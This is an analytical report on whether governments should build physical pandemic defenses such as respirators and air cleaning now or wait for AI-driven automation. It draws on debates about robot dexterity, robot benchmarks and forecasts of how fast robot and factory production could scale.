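But a mask stockpile may be needed before the better tools arrive. Searching for drugs by hand loses most of its value once AI does it better, whereas a mask that protected a nurse during an outbreak in 2031 was useful even if a factory could make a thousand better ones in 2033. MacAskill and Moorhouse list highly destructive technologies among the challenges that may arise before superintelligence can help, and they say people should prepare for those challenges.

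MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss time lags, meaning work that has to begin years before people need the result. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily shorten the process much. Political leaders serve for years at a time and keep many of the beliefs they arrived with. These examples concern people and institutions, so they apply more to deciding on and approving a defense than to producing it, and they don't show that factories will stay slow. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse call for germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors and stockpiles of advanced protective equipment "as soon as possible," but they don't estimate how long either would take.

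They imagine a century of technical change squeezed into ten years. For decision-makers, this would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual pace. A ministry that took six months to approve an order would see about five years' worth of ordinary technical progress in that time. By the time anyone signed the order, the equipment in it and the ministry's picture of the threat might both be out of date.

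### A rule for starting now or waiting

Spaceflight involves a similar choice. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an essay on AI timelines, begins with a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Today's rockets would take 12,000 years and a theoretically possible fusion ship less than fifty, so a crew that left now would probably be overtaken by a later one. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, found that, for a given rate of technical growth, the total time to reach the star, including the wait before departure, has a minimum, so leaving too early or too late delays arrival.

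A simple version for physical defenses needs four quantities. It is an illustration, and none of the writers above proposed it in this form. Let *N* be today and *S* the date when automation becomes usable for the defense in question. Let *L* be the lead time with today's methods and *M* the shorter lead time with automation. A buyer who starts now finishes at *N* + *L*, and a buyer who waits finishes at *S* + *M*. Waiting gives the earlier finish only if

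*S* + *M* < *N* + *L*

Even if automation cut *M* to zero, so that goods appeared the moment someone asked for them, waiting would be better only if *S* were less than *L* away.

If a defense has a lead time of two years and automation becomes usable in four, a buyer who starts now will have the defense in year 2. A buyer who waits for automation will have it in year 4 at the earliest, even if the automated factories can build it instantly. To tell which option finishes sooner, the buyer only needs to judge whether automation will arrive within two years, not exactly when.

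New air-cleaning equipment in most of a country's buildings might have a lead time of twenty years. Work that starts now and keeps to today's methods would finish in year 20. Waiting four years for automation would finish sooner if automation cuts the lead time to under sixteen years. If it cuts the lead time to two years, the work would finish in year 6, fourteen years earlier.

Waiting would let the buyer finish sooner, but the danger may come before the defense is finished either way, and protection would then depend on how much is already in place. A buyer who starts now can also switch to the faster methods when they arrive, unlike a starship crew halfway to Barnard's Star. The table is based on steady installation, at 5 percent of buildings a year with today's methods and 50 percent a year with automation.

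| Year | Start now, keep today's methods | Wait for automation | Start now, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| 6 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

If the danger comes in year 4, a buyer who started now will have covered a fifth of the buildings, while one who waited for faster methods will have covered none. A few months later, the buyer who waited will have covered more than anyone still using the old methods. A buyer who starts now and then switches to the faster methods always has at least as many buildings covered as one who waits. This costs more, because the early fifth is probably more expensive, and those defenses may also be worse.

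How much it helps to finish a fifth of a defense depends on the defense. A half-built vaccine plant makes no vaccine, but partly installed air cleaning can still reduce infections. *My response to AI 2027* guesses that cleaner air cuts the spread of a disease fourfold in the rooms that have it. If a fifth of infections would have happened in those rooms, overall spread falls by 15 percent. A disease that each infected person would have passed to three others then passes to about 2.5, so the outbreak continues. But if the first fifth includes the hospitals, waterworks and power stations, it could help to keep them running.

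Assuming even progress also hides the benefit of doing the paperwork early. Suppose the twenty years consist of two years of writing building rules and signing contracts, followed by eighteen of installation, and that automation arrives in year 4 and cuts installation to one year but does not speed up the paperwork. A buyer who waits for automation before starting finishes in year 7. A buyer who does only the paperwork now finishes in year 5, saving two years at very little cost and without buying any lamps before automation arrives.

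Automation may also improve gradually, in which case waiting saves time only while the lead time is falling by more than one year per year. Suppose lead times shrink continuously at a rate of 30 percent a year. A two-year lead time starts out falling by 0.6 years per year, so the buyer should start at once. A twenty-year lead time starts out falling by six years per year, so a buyer who cared only about the finishing date would wait about six years, until the lead time had dropped to roughly three years and four months, and would finish a little after year 9. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) poses the same question for a 20-year flight to the Alpha Centauri system, where waiting a few years leads to an earlier arrival only if it shortens the journey by more than the wait.

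### Where the argument could break

The comparison so far has been between finishing dates, but a defense only has to be ready by the date the harm could come, *H*. Waiting for automation is good enough whenever *S* + *M* falls before *H*, so automation has to arrive ahead of the harm by at least the shortened lead time. If the harm could come at the end of year 5 and automated production takes six months, automation that arrives in year 4 is soon enough, but the last month of year 5 is too late.

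The case for starting now depends on physical defenses taking longer to build, even with automation, than the time between automation's arrival and the harm. If automation arrives after the harm, waiting for it certainly fails. But it could arrive earlier than the argument assumes. AI-directed human labor needs only the same kind of advance that would make AI dangerous, and Forethought's paper says that companies could in principle roll it out "quite quickly," so the speed-up could arrive at about the same time as dangerous AI.

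Whether that would be enough depends on the steps AI wouldn't speed up. Better-directed workers might cut tooling and production for a large respirator order to about four months, as in the earlier example. If signing the contract takes six months and distribution takes four, the whole job takes fourteen months and misses a twelve-month window. If the ministry has signed the contract in advance, the job takes eight months and fits. But this assumes that workers and firms have already made the full tenfold gain, which could itself take a few years. Davidson and Hadshar say the actual pace will depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

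Robots could also follow sooner than expected. Cotra said that once AI beats the best experts, it might need only a year or two to control enough machines to run chip factories and produce more of itself, though she was very unsure of this. She thinks robotics is progressing quickly because large models and datasets are helping it, as they helped text-based AI. If she is right, the wait for automated factories after AI beats the experts could be about as long as a government takes to complete a single purchase.

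But the first robots probably wouldn't make masks. In Cotra's account, they would work on chips, repairs and raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar expect early robots to specialize in making more robots, because that work will be very valuable. So *S*, the date when a health ministry can use automation, may be well after the first automated factories open.

Some dangers may not come before the speed-up. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, and that progress on some technologies may not speed up until there are more places to run experiments. Those threats would arrive with the new factories or after them. The argument for starting to build defenses now is strongest for harms that need expert advice and very little equipment.

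Even if automation comes after the danger, the delay may be short. A ministry that waits for automation will be unprotected from the day the danger arrives until its goods are delivered. If automation comes a year after the danger and production then takes six months, the ministry is unprotected for eighteen months. If each takes a month, it is unprotected for only two, and some attackers would need longer than that to prepare. Cotra would like to stretch crunch time from one year to ten or more, partly so that society can use AI's help for longer before the systems become too powerful. That would give automated production far more time to deliver, but a ministry placing orders today can't count on governments and companies agreeing to it.

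## Whether AI can do factory and building work

After an AI system designs a better mask, people or machines still have to mold it, pack it and carry it to a hospital. The forecasts of tenfold output and yearly doubling both assume that AI will be able to direct people, and later machines, to do this work. Binder has tried to check that assumption task by task.

### How much of heavy industry needs hands

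Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, must already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Such a system could learn to run machines much as people do. People are usually passable on an unfamiliar machine within hours and proficient within months. Binder concedes that an AI might be able to program and do paperwork but not operate a crane, though he doesn't expect this.

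So far, AI has made somewhat more progress on computer work than on physical work. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12 percent. This doesn't refute his argument, because he doesn't count today's systems as AGI. But his argument implies capable robots only once AI can do every remote job, and an AI could become dangerous well before then.

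In July 2026, Binder estimated how much of the work in an automated economy would need a body. He went back to his input-output tables and imagined an economy that makes things as the United States does now, but with robots and chips in place of workers, and puts its output into growth. Consumer goods and most services almost vanish from such an economy, leaving mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. He then looked up those industries' occupations in O*NET, a US database that breaks jobs into work activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to do them.

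Binder puts handwork at 33 percent of the labor and divides it into factory work (about half), field work (32 percent) and maintenance and repair (18 percent). The last three rows of the table multiply the 33 percent by each of these shares.

| Kind of work | Share of labor | What would replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, coordination and data collection, or tasks that are no longer needed | Just over half | Software, or nothing |
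| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Handwork in factories | About 16% | Robot arms, grippers and specialized machines |
| Handwork outdoors | About 11% | Rugged mobile machines, some of which don't exist yet |
| Handwork in maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots |

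Binder's sorting involves a lot of judgment, and he calls the three kinds of handwork approximate. A factory worker spends part of the day fixing machines, and a repairer does plenty of routine servicing. For construction, he writes that the rigorous method would be to grade each building task from already demonstrated to truly hard, but he hasn't done that. He argues instead from the general character of the work. Building a factory's shell involves large pieces and coarse movements, machines already supply most of the force, and companies choose flat sites near transport and can repeat the same design. Those are good reasons for optimism about new factories, but they don't apply to jobs such as working in the crowded ceiling of an old hospital.

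### Brooks's objection from touch

Rodney Brooks raises the strongest doubts about whether robots can do the handwork. He began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, and his companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that people depend on touch far more than the makers of humanoid robots realize. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

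In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She fails to pick up a match several times, turns one around clumsily once she has it, and takes four times as long to light it.

Brooks's larger point is that nobody can record, store and play back touch as they can sound and images. AI learned to handle speech and images by training on recordings, and engineers had already spent decades working out which parts of a sound or picture a person needs to understand it. Brooks reports that the robot makers Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids on video of people at work, which doesn't show how hard a finger presses or when an object starts to slip. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was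 more than ten years away. In January, Brooks (2026) predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036," though he allowed that it might improve markedly before then.

Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but he thinks industry can mostly manage without one that does. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Like Brooks, he cites evidence from people with numbed fingertips, who grip too hard and fumble but can still hold a brimming glass without spilling it.

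He adds that many factory tasks don't need a general-purpose hand. An engineer can bolt a welding torch to a robot arm, so the arm doesn't have to grip it. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the twisting force, and other machines wrap tape or splice wires. A person usually still feeds in the parts, which takes much less dexterity than the task itself.

Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to, because Brooks is attacking the claim that humanoids will step into existing jobs unchanged, and Binder's automated factories rely on restructuring the jobs. When a reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job, Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that people without arms can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them."

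But the hook shows only that a crude gripper is enough when a human brain controls it. The wearer has a lifetime of experience with objects and can probably feel some of the load through the shoulder that pulls the cable. Binder assumes a controller as capable as a person, whereas Brooks doubts that present methods will produce one. When another reader suggested that a robot working at a third of human speed could still be useful, Brooks answered that he thought the current approaches wouldn't learn the tasks at all, so speed wasn't his point.

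Restructuring also works best where somebody can redesign the whole workplace. Binder himself expects trouble with floppy objects such as cables, and with work that people do by feel where they can't see, such as reaching a connector behind a flange. He guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few percent of tasks and find a larger share awkward.

Binder and Brooks also disagree about how long the missing pieces would take. Binder thinks they are ordinary engineering that companies could finish during a build-out lasting several years. If Brooks is right that robots need a new science of touch, the wait could be much longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. That estimate is based on research done by people. AIs doing the research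 might shorten it, but they would still have to build robot hands and wear them out to test their ideas.

### Robots under test in 2026

The broadest recent test supports part of each man's case. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons run between September 17 and October 28, 2026, at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories in Asia. In each comparison, two AI systems attempted the same task with the same robot and objects, and the evaluators didn't know which system was which. Five of the eight systems were models built for robots, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The other three were general AI agents from leading companies.

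The general agents did about as well as the specialized robot models, as one would expect if Binder is right that general intelligence carries over to operating machines. But none of the systems completed tasks reliably in these varied settings.

The researchers also gave the robot models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, to see how well they could learn a particular job. With a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, no model completed any of its five tasks, and on average they got between 13 and 23 percent of the way through. The other three types of robot in the study were arms, which most factories would use, so the humanoid result matters more for repairs and building work. The best model also differed from one type of arm to another, and how well a model did without training poorly predicted how well it did afterward, so a buyer couldn't choose a model for a mask line from its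 general reputation.

Sergey Arkhangelskiy introduced a test called PhAIL that helps separate the limits of a robot's body from the limits of its AI. It measures how quickly a robot arm moves items, as in warehouse work. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, people moved 1,331 items an hour with their own hands and 330 when steering the robot by remote control. The best AI model moved 64 an hour, completed 48.5 percent of the work, and failed or needed help about every four minutes.

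The remote operators' result gives some support to Binder, because an intelligent controller did all the work with a crude gripper. But the gripper and remote controls reduced the operators' speed by three-quarters. Robots can make up for this by working longer. A person working by hand moves about 53,000 items in 40 hours. A robot at the remote operators' pace would move slightly more in a week of nonstop work. At the AI model's pace, it would move about 11,000, and someone would have to deal with roughly 2,500 interruptions.

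Binder's six-week payback time for a $30,000 robot assumed that it works at human speed. At a quarter of that speed, payback would take nearly six months, which is still very quick for industrial equipment. At the AI model's speed, it would take more than two years, even if the person handling the interruptions worked for free. Warehouse picking on one model of arm is a narrow test, though, and PhAIL used an older version of one of the AI models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

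Results from smaller studies need more caution. Arkhangelskiy notes that researchers usually judge robot models on 25 or fewer trials per condition and almost never report the uncertainty. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the lighting, layout and equipment the same across trials and have expert human operators attempt the tasks through the same robots, but they run only ten trials of each of their 18 real-world tasks. A robot that truly succeeds half the time will score from three to seven out of ten in about 89 percent of such tests, so two equally good robots could easily get very different scores.

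Simulated tests can mislead even more. Robots now succeed 89.4 percent of the time on RLBench, a set of simulated handling tasks, according to Stanford HAI, compared with the 12 percent for real household tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much simulation overstates a robot's ability, but it suggests that a ministry should put little weight on simulated results when judging whether a robot can work in a clinic.

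### From a demonstration to a working day

Skeptics have also been too pessimistic about demonstrations. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, proposed a humanoid robot Olympics of fifteen everyday tasks, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out. Brooks cited the list as evidence that humanoids had far to go. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing most of the tasks with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and Holson wrote a harder list.

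Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* reports that, as a result, Holson cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He still expects it to take a long time to get from a successful video to a product, because a different table or lighting can affect how well a robot works. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had cars on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Some in the industry expect robots to be ready much sooner. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips and software to robot makers, told journalists in March 2025 that it was "a few-years-away problem," as Scientific American reported.

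The robots with long track records mostly do simple tasks in places their owners control. Industry has installed millions of pre-programmed robot arms, and Amazon runs more than a million mobile warehouse robots. A Sawyer, a factory robot from one of Brooks's earlier companies, had worked 35,236 hours at an Oregon plant, or about four years of continuous running, when its owner shut it down in late 2025.

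Humanoids have a much shorter record. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market-research page and therefore a weak source, reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage bins for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. Paid work is better evidence than a video, but at a minute per bin, this work would amount to about 1,700 hours, less than a full-time worker puts in over a year.

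Outside factories, Binder lists driverless mining trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar, and excavators and pile-drivers that Built Robotics runs on construction sites. These machines do machine-operating jobs, which make up 6 percent of his breakdown, and he gives no figures for how much building they do. They are also weak evidence that AI can do handwork, such as threading a cable through a wall.

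A service that seems automatic can depend on a lot of human help, as Waymo's does. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes staff who answer passengers, others who send commands to cars that cannot proceed on their own, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for people to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A mask factory that relied on remote helpers could fail the same way in a pandemic, when many robots would need help at once and some of the helpers would be ill.

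### People as the hands

AI-directed human labor avoids most of the dexterity problem because the worker supplies the hands and the sense of touch. Gao and Huang (2026) offer indirect evidence that directing the work is easier for AI than doing it. With help from language models and 31 human experts, they broke 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small actions. On their automation index, which runs from 0 to 1, planning and design averaged 0.499 and physical work with tools averaged 0.054. An AI that can't hold a drill may still be able to tell someone where to drill, in what order, and what to check before closing the panel. The index is an estimate, though, and isn't based on observing AI systems at work.

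There is much less direct evidence that such guidance makes manual workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar's twofold gain doesn't come from a trial comparing workers with and without an AI coach. Part of the gap between average workers and the best ones may be strength, patience or years of practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't provide on the first day.

Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a car door. This is an early, very simple case of people doing physical work for a machine, and it shows that a company can hire people for the few actions its machines can't perform. But closing a car door takes no skill, so the example is little evidence of whether AI could guide a newcomer through wiring an ultraviolet lamp.

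Binder's expectation that people will move to whatever tasks the machines can't do also depends on AI making them competent at those tasks quickly.

### How the defenses compare

Masks and filters are among the easiest products to automate. A machine presses rubber or silicone into the same mold thousands of times, in a building that engineers arranged around it. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on manufacturing, explains why such work doesn't need general-purpose robots. If a product takes 1,000 motions, a line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, can match 1,000 general-purpose robots that each do the whole job. If each device also costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar. According to the essay, AI will probably contribute mainly by designing these lines and their parts. For respirators, that would speed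 up mold design and factory tooling, while the molding is already largely mechanical. Soft straps might be awkward for a robot to attach, but a designer could replace them with a clip.

Large transformers are harder to automate, although they are also made in factories. Winding the coils means bending and routing stiff material, which is one of the jobs Binder is least sure robots can do. Machines that repeat the same motion also help less with custom designs.

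Building a new vaccine plant involves several classes of work. Excavators and cranes could do much of the groundwork and the frame. Running pipes, ducts and cables and connecting equipment is finer work, which Binder groups with maintenance and repair. He suggests moving it into factories, where workers or robots could assemble whole rooms and test them before delivery, as some builders already do with power equipment. The owner of a new plant can choose this method because the building doesn't exist yet.

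Fitting air-cleaning equipment into existing buildings is the hardest case for automation. The installer may have to work on a ladder above a suspended ceiling, around pipes that aren't on any drawing, and push connectors together by feel. Binder's remedies are to design the building for machines from the start, or to scrap old equipment that robots can't service. Neither is much use to a health ministry with thousands of old schools and clinics. *Toward deep automation* treats one-off assembly as hard to automate but unimportant because it is rare. That makes sense for the machines on a production line, which workers assemble once, but air cleaning would require a slightly different one-off job in every building.

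A ministry can make installation easier by choosing simpler equipment. A free-standing purifier that plugs into a wall socket comes fully assembled from the factory and needs no electrician, but somebody still has to carry it indoors. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no one had plausibly demonstrated a robot taking a package from a vehicle and leaving it inside a house. For lamps and ducted filters, AI is most likely to speed up installation by helping new recruits do work that now takes an experienced installer. A ministry would therefore learn more from a trial with a few hundred recruits in real buildings than from another robot competition.

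## How fast robots and factories can be multiplied

Even if AI learns within a few years to fit lamps, run pipes and pack masks as well as a person, companies will still have to build the robots. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has studied how long that would take. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) measured how fast robot output is growing now, looked at past emergencies that sped up production of other goods, and checked which factories and parts would run short.

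### The starting point

Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output for five types of robot, and how long each type took to double on its 2022–2025 trend.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

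Production of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière don't consider the trend reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. If output kept doubling every six months, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure they consider very speculative. Four-legged robots are a better guide because buyers already use them for inspection and security work.

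Later counts show humanoid shipments still growing at nearly the same pace. Companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The firm expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, up from the 16,000 it counted for 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, so output would be doubling about every seven months. The 2026 total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), so the forecast looks likely to hold.

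Other firms' counts differ. Omdia put global humanoid robot shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The difference between the counts equals only about two months of growth at the current rate.

More importantly, few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13 percent went to factories and 5 percent to warehouses, roughly 4,000 robots in total, and Vedomosti reported in December that industrial use was still mostly experimental. Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027, which would require a sharp change in who buys humanoids.

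Ordinary factory robots are much more numerous, but their growth is much slower. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 percent, and now run about 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, yearly installations would take about ten years to double.

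### What sudden demand has done to production

These trends come from a world where robots can't do most manual jobs. If they suddenly could, nearly every employer would want them. This would be a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in demand like those in wars and pandemics. Denain and Rivière collected six historical cases and compared how much output grew each year before and after the shock. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

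| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2x | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7x | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4x | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1x | 4.65x | 4.7x | 5 months |
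| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2x | 30 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1x | 1.7x | 1.7x | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Rubber and drones fall outside that range. The rubber industry started from almost nothing, so its first few plants produced enormous percentage growth, but building the industry still took four years even with massive government funding. The drone figure is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's own description of small workshops that scaled up to more than two million drones a year without conventional factories.

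To apply the range to robots, they multiply each type's current yearly growth factor by the acceleration. Drone output, for example, has recently grown about 1.29-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.8-fold, or a doubling in about 14 months. They get doubling times of 10 to 16 months for the established types and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. For robot arms alone, the same calculation gives about 10 to 20 months, because arms start from the slowest trend.

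This method assumes that a product already growing fast will speed up by the same factor as one barely growing. Six cases are too few to establish that, and the assumption matters most for humanoids. Denain and Rivière suppose that growth in humanoid output slows to a doubling every nine months, and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock hits. Their historical range then gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Reaching 10 million would require output to grow 3.7-fold a year for three years, which is faster than fighter plane output grew but slower than US tank output did. Reaching 30 million would require more than fivefold growth every year, which none of the six industries achieved.

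Robots could also attract more money than any of these products did, since a machine that replaces manual workers would be worth buying in almost every industry. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

Production of even simple goods can be slow to increase. Artillery shells are far simpler than robots, armies wanted them badly, and companies had made them for generations, but output in the United States and Europe took well over a year to double.

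### Factories and parts

A sudden rise in demand can't raise output much above the existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China if cost is not a constraint. Chinese factories more commonly take 10 to 12 months, and comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Much of the time goes into installing and testing precise equipment and getting a new process to work reliably, so putting up the building faster shortens only part of the schedule.

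Companies in the West can save more than a year by converting existing car plants. Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 10 months for a full assembly conversion in the United States. Ford switched its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from gasoline to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

Denain and Rivière also estimate how much factory space robots would need. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year in its 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon. They assume it will make 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The factory currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on a goal that Agility is far from reaching, though the similarity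 to car plants makes it more believable.

Tesla is now testing how quickly a car company can do this. In October 2026 it announced that it had started making its Optimus humanoid robot in Fremont, California, in a space where it used to build electric cars. Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), though he warned investors that output would grow slowly at first. He had earlier said he expected a very slow start because the production line is entirely new and the robot needs about 10,000 different parts, according to Habertürk's *Tesla Optimus insansı robotu Fremont fabrikasında üretime başladı*. Tesla hasn't said how many it has made, according to Infobae's *Tesla comienza a fabricar robots Optimus* (2026).

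Even a finished robot factory needs parts from other companies. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number each robot needs. Most components are plentiful. Companies make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. But the world makes enough torque sensors, which measure twisting force, for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million.

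Reducers would run out sooner. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades the motor's speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Companies make about 3 million precision planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The humanoid in the Epoch study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, so the supply of either type is enough for about 500,000 robots a year, and only if no other customers get any.

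That is ten times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects for 2026, so at the recent growth rate makers would reach the limit in about two years. Musk's target of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, would be twice the limit if Optimus needs as many reducers as the study's humanoid. It may need more, because the study's robot has fairly simple hands, while each Optimus hand has about 50 actuators, the motorized units that move its joints. If most makers chose hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and current supply would then be enough for fewer than 170,000 robots a year. If Binder is right that industry can mostly manage with crude grippers, companies could build more robots than that with the same supply.

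Reducer makers can expand, though. Their tolerances are thousandths of a millimeter, far looser than chipmakers', and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and they think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then considered factories and parts together to estimate what companies could be making at the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. The table gives yearly production rates.

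| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible, with fast expansion | Would need things to go unusually well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical cases, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. The humanoid estimates are more believable because they are based on specific factories and parts and don't require growth faster than any past case.

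Forecasts that don't assume a demand shock are far lower. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, forecasts that companies will ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 10 to 20 times that, mostly because they assume robots will soon be able to do most manual work. If that happens in 2030 instead of 2027, companies will have more factories to build on, but they will still need a few years to reach millions of robots a year.

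The Epoch study also leaves AI out of the production process and assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. It excludes the possibility that robots help to build more robots, an effect it expects to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production.

Robots would probably save little time early in the expansion, because labor for the robot plants is not scarce. Denain and Rivière calculate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operators, whom companies could train while the buildings went up. Better engineering could save more time. An AI might design a robot that uses fewer reducers, or find a way to test new factory equipment in weeks instead of months. The estimates are therefore most reliable for the first year or two, and may greatly understate the speed of expansion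 after that.

### Why yearly doubling looks slow at first

Even at Davidson and Hadshar's rate of about one doubling a year, growth adds few robots while the number is small. If companies doubled their output every year from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, they would make 512,000 in 2030, only about 5 percent of 10 million.

To reach 10 million a year, output would have to grow 625-fold, which is about 9.3 doublings. That would take more than nine years at one doubling a year, or more than four and a half years at one doubling every six months, the middle of the four-to-eight-month range in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. Starting from a higher output would shorten these times by years.

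| Starting output | Doublings needed to reach 10 million a year | Time at 6 months each | Time at 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (humanoids, 2025) | 9.3 | 4.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 50,000 (humanoids, forecast for 2026) | 7.6 | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 200,000 (humanoids, assumed for end of 2027) | 5.6 | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 600,000 (industrial robots, 2025) | 4.1 | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |

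The last row matters for defenses made in factories, where robot arms can work beside a conveyor without legs. By the Epoch method, annual production of arms might double every 10 to 20 months if demand rose suddenly. It would then reach 10 million a year in about three and a half to seven years, sooner than humanoid production would if it doubled every year from the 2025 level.

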